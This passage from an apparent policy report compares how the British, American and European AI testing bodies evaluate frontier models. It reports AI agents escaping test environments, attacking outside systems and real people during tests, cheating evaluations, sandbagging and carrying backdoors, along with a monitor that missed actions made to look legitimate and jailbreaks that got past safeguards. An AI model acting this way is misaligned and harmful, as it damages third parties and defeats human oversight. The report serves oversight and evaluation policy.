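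AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. Internet access is no longer the default, and staff have to justify it. Most testing could resume by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

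OpenAI went further after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the company now trains its frontier models offline, using stored web pages instead of the live internet. Agents that OpenAI used to test the new arrangements still found ways out of their virtual machines, but the company says it has fixed the flaws that let them out.

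Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the same model's actions in another incident, during a contractor's test, because the model's reasoning made them look legitimate.

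Configuration mistakes have continued. In a test that AISI reported in December, a misconfigured router let OpenAI's models reach protected parts of a simulated network more easily than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This gave the models an advantage inside the range, so it affected the accuracy of the result rather than the safety of outsiders.

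### Whether the tester should follow the same rules

On 12 October, eleven days after announcing that most of its testing could resume, AISI published advice for developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls AISI considers most urgent, partly because risks now arise while companies are still developing their models. AISI said it was not seeking to make these measures mandatory.

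AISI should meet at least the standard of containment and incident reporting that it asks of developers. There is a case for exempting a government tester from some rules, such as a requirement to run every model with its filters on, because it has to switch off safeguards to find out what a model could do for an attacker. That argument does not extend to containment. A malicious change to a maintainer's software does the same damage whether a company or a government runs the agent, and a tester that removes the filters has more reason than most to control where its agents can go.

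AISI has met part of that standard voluntarily. It published its report a week after discovering the incident, notified GitHub and the people affected, and had staff scan about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. It also shared the records with METR, the non-profit that ran early replication tests, for an independent review, which was still under way when AISI published its own investigation on 23 October. But AISI chose METR and worked out the scope of the review with it, so this check depends on AISI's cooperation, much as AISI depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

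## The American institute and its turn to national security

President Biden gave the Department of Commerce new duties on AI in an executive order of October 2023. The department created the US AI Safety Institute that November to support this work, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Britain founded its institute in the same month, but the United States put its own inside NIST, which had long experience of measurement and standards.

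Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, released the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the institute's three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to set out and spread safe practices, and to support institutions and coordination in the field. The institute wanted to address the lack of standard metrics for frontier models and the immature methods for testing them. The three goals did not mention particular dangers, whereas the British government had named deception and replication as abilities to test.

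NIST also set up a consortium in which companies, universities and other organisations could advise on measuring AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it was hard to tell what the group had done.

The institute got access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024. Late that year NIST announced that the institute and AISI had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before deployment. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered the model's safeguards, which publicly known jailbreaks got past in most of the cases the American testers tried. The testers had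 limited time before each release, presented their findings as preliminary and did not declare either model safe.

The domains did not include replication or deception. The AI development tasks came closest to testing for loss of control, but a high score on them does not show whether a model could copy itself or would mislead its operators.

### The new remit of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. He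 objected to restricting developers, but he still assigned CAISI a good deal of security testing.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish its evaluations where appropriate. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

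| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Strengthen American AI and keep it secure |
| Standards | Metrics and testing methods for frontier AI | Voluntary security standards, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Relations with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Testing | Biology, hacking, AI development and safeguards, in the joint tests | Capabilities that may threaten national security |
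| Foreign models | Not among the three goals | Their capabilities, spread, backdoors and covert malicious behaviour |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard against what the administration considers foreign overregulation |
| Replication and deception | Not among the three goals | Not among the listed tasks |

The institute's daily testing work changed less than its new name suggests. It had already tested for biological and hacking abilities under Biden, and it still depended on developers' consent. The purpose of the tests and the attention to foreign models changed more. The institute's earlier goals did not explicitly include loss of control, so the Trump administration did not have to remove it. Loss of control was part of the British institute's founding remit and remained so after that institute changed its name.

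### What remains of loss-of-control testing

CAISI's search for covert malicious behaviour in foreign models comes fairly close to a test for deception. Such behaviour could come from a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone who knows about it take control of a system or make it misbehave. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs until it saw the name of a particular company, and then start inserting flaws. Testers would have the same difficulty as with sandbagging, because the model would behave well in nearly every test. But a backdoor has to be planted by someone, whereas AISI uses its sabotage tests to look for harmful behaviour that nobody planned, which could appear in an American model as easily as in a Chinese one.

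The instruction about Communist Party talking points also concerns a propensity, so the White House did ask CAISI to measure something models do without being told to, though on a subject far from loss of control. Testers can measure this propensity by asking a model ordinary political questions and comparing its answers with the party's positions.

CAISI has also studied agents that cheat in evaluations. For an evaluator, cheating is mainly a measurement problem, but researchers could also use records of it to study deception by checking whether the agent hid the cheating or reported it.

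CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have focused on skills. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model from Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It judged the model to be the most capable from China when it was released, but still behind the leading American models.

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot released it and before the company was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to develop a working attack, or exploit, for each one. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable American models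 reached it for an average of 20 of the 41.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly available model at hacking. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

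One success in ten attempts is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 2% to 40%, based on the Wilson interval used above for AISI's July test. The average number of steps is better evidence that K3 was weaker, because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

The institutes did not test for replication, but these results are somewhat relevant to it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. Once its weights were public, an agent built on K3 would not have to steal them, though it would still have to complete the other steps that RepliBench covers. The test network had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent could remain hidden.

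### More testing and less publication

CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

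The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. This brought CAISI closer to the security agencies, since the Commerce Department had asked it in 2025 to lead unclassified evaluations. Experts from across the government can take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful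 models and how much the public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing its findings as far as possible. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, but argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He added that CAISI had published findings of serious weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

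The pause was not complete. On 23 July CAISI published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and updated it in August. Khanna complained that month that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, even though the Action Plan had asked for such work. In November the Associated Press still said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

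Outsiders can therefore learn little about what CAISI has found from a count of 40 evaluations. They would need to know which models it tested, what it asked them to do, how they performed and whether the developers changed anything as a result. Some of these details could help an attacker, but CAISI could publish a summary of a model's abilities without explaining how to reproduce them, as it did for Kimi K3.

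### The voluntary hacking tests

Trump had signed the new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

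The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators could prepare their defences. Trump ruled out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

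The administration finished the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A White House official announced this on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

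Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify than secrecy about the test questions. Developers need to know how the government will treat their models, and their customers need to know whether access to a model might suddenly end. In a letter that August, senators asked for a public and durable framework and for the standards the administration uses when it limits access to advanced models (U.S. Senate, 2026).

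The senators may have had a recent case in mind. Earlier in 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence.

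The US government restricted a model, but its testers' findings do not seem to have been decisive. In Britain, AISI's findings reach ministers, who have no power to stop a release.

### A small institute close to the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

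CAISI's budget is small for the number of models it has to test. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV on 30 November put it at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. Transformer had estimated in July that AISI's funding was almost six times CAISI's, but it counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. CAISI does have strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI.

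Transformer found that OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with discovering several weaknesses and CAISI with none. AISI may have found more because it has more staff, or CAISI may have reported its findings confidentially.

Some members of Congress want to establish CAISI in law. As it stood in July, the AI Security and Innovation Act would have written CAISI's duties into statute and raised its funding to $20 million. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, moved CAISI out of NIST, and had it license the organisations that audit AI models. A statute would make CAISI harder to close or ignore, but would not by itself require officials to follow its findings.

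Meanwhile the White House has brought the institute closer. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters thought this might bring the institute more money and prominence. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

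The institute's latest name replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", a term Trump chose because he thought it better reflected the technology's promise. The change does not signal a new interest in losing control of machines. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every mental task (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), but the institute tests models that exist now.

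### Whether to keep the remit narrow

A narrow remit suits a small institute. Hacking is relatively easy to measure, because testers can check whether an exploit gives the attacker control of a computer. Deception is harder to score, because testers have to judge why a model made a false statement. An institute with $10 million a year may do more good by measuring a few dangers well than by attempting everything AISI does.

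Government testers also have closely guarded knowledge, and in 2023 the British government gave this as a reason for state testing. CAISI can draw on this knowledge through TRAINS and the classified facilities. A university or private evaluator could study a model's honesty without secret information, so it makes some sense for the government to concentrate on the tests that only it can run.

A focus on security may also have helped the institute survive. Trump revoked the order behind its creation, but his administration renamed it and gave it more to do. Members of both parties later defended it, and Budd argued for it largely on the grounds of competition with China. However, a politically acceptable mission did not protect its director in April or its publications in June.

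Secrecy is a drawback of this approach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and executive discretion. He also thought it distracts from AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Security testing does not have to be this secretive, since CAISI published its assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi under much the same remit.

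The neglect of models' own tendencies is a more serious weakness. The government's new framework measures how well a model can hack, which helps predict what a criminal could do with it but does not show whether the model would attack a stranger while working on a task for an honest user. Models differed greatly in this respect in AISI's simulations, and the companies' disclosures of July 2026 concerned agents that had attacked outsiders during tests.

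A test of a model's skill can miss what the model will do unprompted. CAISI and AISI reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the institutes asked it to. Khanna wrote that in August the model escaped from a test environment run by others and reached the open internet. The institutes had given some warning in July by reporting that K3 had considerable hacking skill and weak safeguards, but they had not examined whether it would leave its test environment unprompted.

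Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press a more ordinary example. Testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. They have to examine all its steps. CAISI already needs to do this to catch agents that cheat, so it could look for unrequested attacks in the same records.

This would fit CAISI's current remit, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network is a cybersecurity threat whether a criminal sent it or it was looking for a shortcut. AISI ran its September test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so CAISI could run similar tests without exposing outsiders to its agents.

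## Access to unreleased models in Britain and the European Union

Neither the American institute nor Britain's AISI can make a developer hand over a model. AISI is further limited because most of the models it wants to test belong to foreign companies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of these companies to let American agencies test their models first. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But this power is much clearer for models already on sale than for unreleased ones.

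### What each kind of access shows

A tester who has only the interface that customers use can measure how often a model admits to being an AI, or give an agent RepliBench's replication tasks. But if the model refuses a task or a filter blocks it, the tester cannot tell whether the model could have done it.

Developers can remove this obstacle by switching off the filters or supplying a version that refuses fewer requests. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a test that depended on such access. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. An agent that had to break into other people's computers to copy itself would need some of the same skills.

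A version without safeguards is a poorer guide to how honestly the public version will behave, since the developer may have changed more than the model's willingness to help. To assess honesty, testers need the version that customers will get, but they do not always receive it in working order. AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because of a configuration issue, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

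Access to a model's written reasoning matters less in replication tests than in deception tests, where it can help testers tell a lie from a mistake. Testers who want to examine more than a model's written output need access to its internal activity. A developer can provide this by sharing the weights or by running the testers' software on its own computers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is a useful check for sandbagging, but AISI often has to do without it. If a model failed to install a copy of itself on another machine, testers could train it on a few records of successful installations and then give it similar tasks. If its score jumped, the model probably had most of the skill already and had either been holding back or misunderstood the task. A slow improvement would suggest that it was learning something new.

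Long agent runs quickly use up the days before a release. AISI tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but four days leave little time to investigate a strange result, design a better test and repeat it. The developer also needs time to fix any problems before the launch.

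Testers find some faults only after a product is released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, to learn how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. It combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

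### The request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to the Greek news report *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from enikos.gr.

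AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. But according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote in its letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Both accounts could be true, since AISI may have known that Anthropic was keeping the model in America but not why.

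A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted American systems to be secure before the country's partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

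A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's article, which Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, called the request a change of policy. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra does not show whether the policy changed, because American agencies could have tested that model first. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The British government did not criticise the request, and said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

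The White House had some reason for caution. AISI often tests models with their safeguards off, and each additional organisation that holds such a model adds to the risk that it will leak or cause damage. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, their operators would want to fix them first. AI hacking was also in the news. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that, the day before Politico's report, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

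But testing second could leave AISI no time with a model before release. If a developer launched the model as soon as the American agencies had finished, AISI would receive it on the same day as paying customers, and the developer could not fix any faults AISI found until after the launch.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has publicly confirmed it did not receive. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI and Anthropic had launched on 22 September. The timing makes the link plausible, but neither company confirmed it.

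### What AISI received afterwards

The Trump administration dropped its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He named no others, so his announcement did not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing their models.

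Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer because the White House could have made its request well before Politico heard of it.

AISI's later work is better evidence. Its October study of Mythos 5 also covered Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so AISI evidently had some form of access to both by then, though only after their launch. AISI's results of 1 December cover two OpenAI models, both of which it tested before release. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is de Zoete's letter, which does not establish that the Zero Energy runs in particular took place before the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the evidence that AISI tested it earlier comes from the dates in Diario TI.

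By then AISI had regained early access to at least one company's newest model through diplomacy. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

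### Whether Britain should compel access

Only new legislation could give AISI the power to demand a model, and the government has still not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not help AISI examine a model before it is used in an attack, though it could help a hospital recover from one. According to ITPro, the bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours.

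On 4 September, before the White House's request became public, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements. Burnham announced no such requirements on 30 November.

One argument for putting AISI on a statutory footing is that developers choose which models it tests. They have the most reason to withhold a model when the results might be embarrassing or when another government objects. AISI's published results could then give too favourable a picture of the industry, even if every test was sound. A law could also set how much access testers get, so AISI would not have to negotiate with each company over visible reasoning or fine-tuning, and companies that cooperated would not bear burdens that their rivals avoided.

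Some people worry that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill will soften its findings to keep it. AISI's dealings with OpenAI offer some evidence against this. On 28 September, AISI published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and six weeks later it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. But this is only one company, and outsiders cannot know whether AISI may have withheld other findings.

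At least one developer, Anthropic, might accept a legal duty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a November essay that AI legislation cover testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

A British law would probably cover only models sold in Britain, which is a serious limitation. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A developer that disliked the law could also launch its models in Britain months late, and this would hurt British customers more than the developer. Parliament could try to require any company that does business in Britain to let AISI test all its unreleased models, including those it did not plan to sell there. That would give Britain more leverage, but it would put a company in a difficult position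 if the American government told it to refuse.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that US export controls in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the company's models, and that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid breaking the controls. If the British and US governments gave an American company contradictory orders, it would very likely obey the US government.

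Compulsion might also lose AISI the informal cooperation of developers. Much of what they give it is hard to specify in a statute, such as early notice of a launch, a version of a model with fewer refusals, or a conversation with the engineer who knows why a test keeps failing. A company's lawyers might advise it to supply only what the law required. Britain could reduce this risk by giving the power to a separate regulator, which would use it only when a company refused AISI. Britain would still face the harder problem of models sold only abroad.

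Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that test AI, using AISI's Inspect software as a common standard, and to lead research on problems such as tracing what agents do. This would make AISI useful even when a developer withheld a model. But none of this work would let AISI find faults in time for the developer to fix them before release.

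### The Commission's power to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra legal duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

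Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic risk investigation. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation.

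The Commission can request access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover more than a customer's interface. But the article does not mention a version without safeguards, the chain of thought or fine-tuning, so a provider could dispute access to each. The Commission must give reasons for its request and set a deadline for access. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

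The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's right to demand access is therefore clearest after release, by which time AISI would ideally have finished its testing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which may be well before release. The Commission then knows that a powerful model is coming, but it doesn't learn from the notification whether the model can deceive people or copy itself.

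Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that breaks its duties under the Act, supplies misleading information or ignores an order to reduce a risk.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act gives little detail on how a provider should test for particular risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail until European technical standards are ready. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

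The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and deception among the possible causes. It treats a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as sources of risk, so a developer that tests only whether its model can replicate when told to does not do all that the Code expects.

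Signatories must also have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for these risks, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need external evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one that has already been through an acceptable assessment. It also does not need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

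The exception for similar models spares developers from repeating every test after a small update. But the developer makes the comparison first, partly from benchmark scores, which measure ability and may not reveal a change in how a model behaves. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, but an update could also make a model behave worse. For loss of control, a developer would need to compare the models' propensities directly before it could reasonably skip the outside test.

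The Code is more specific than the Act about access after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent information requests in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. These requests require developers to supply documents and answers, but don't give the Commission access to their models.

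| Provision of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Use by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Information requests in late August |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | None reported |
| Article 93 | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None reported |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | None reported |

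The Union has obtained some restricted models by negotiation instead. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, after discussions with the Commission. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had also received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Techzine reported that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, so at that point the Union's legal powers had given it no more access to this model than Britain's voluntary arrangement had given AISI. This is probably because Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 on the European market, and a British law would be limited in the same way.

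The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. The Commission will also need people who can use the platform. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) pointed out that AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. The AI Office offered its technology specialists contracts that it renewed yearly for at most six years, and in April 2026 it had still not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which it had advertised in 2024. Farrell argued that Europe needed both AISI's expertise and the Commission's enforcement powers. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts if it is short of staff, but it would have to check that they were not also working for the developers whose models they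 would test.

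## Outside evaluators, from contractors to embedded evaluators

The European Commission may appoint outside experts to test a model, and Britain's AISI has worked with such experts from the start. In its November 2023 command paper, the British government promised that the institute would support private evaluators instead of competing with them. By February 2024 the institute had 22 partner organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits and Faculty.

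METR and Apollo built tests of agents, including the phishing attack and the trading simulation for the Bletchley summit. Redwood Research, a California non-profit, studies how people can safely use a model that may be working against them. Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity company, contributed its knowledge of how attackers work, and Faculty, a London AI company, worked on getting past models' safeguards.

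AISI pays for outside work through contracts and grants, and in 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests. A contract suits a test that AISI can already specify, and a grant gives researchers more freedom to choose their methods. A bounty can attract people AISI has never heard of, but they may do a lot of work without being paid.

Developers use many of the same organisations. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs as its outside testers. It had given them early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. According to a summary by the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that this never depends on whether the results are favourable. METR takes no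 payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the developer's models.

### What outside testers need

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, says that outside testers need a version of the model without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and regular conversations with the developer's own testers. The developer's testers know how to get the best performance out of the model and can share their results for comparison.

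AISI planned three levels of testing, moving to the next if it found something worrying. The first level, automated tests, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The second adds a week or two of manual work, in which testers look for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and closely read some of its successes and failures. The third can include experiments with human volunteers and takes several weeks. AISI described these levels as an ideal it was still working towards. The four days it had with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's launch in November 2026 were enough for the first level at most.

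To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before it receives a model. This also makes it harder for testers to pick whichever analysis gives the most interesting result. AISI was considering running most of its tests on an earlier, similar model, but researchers do not yet know how to show that two models are similar enough.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, so AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to do so. These methods could let a tester run secret questions on a secret model without either side having to trust the other.

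### What each kind of tester can see

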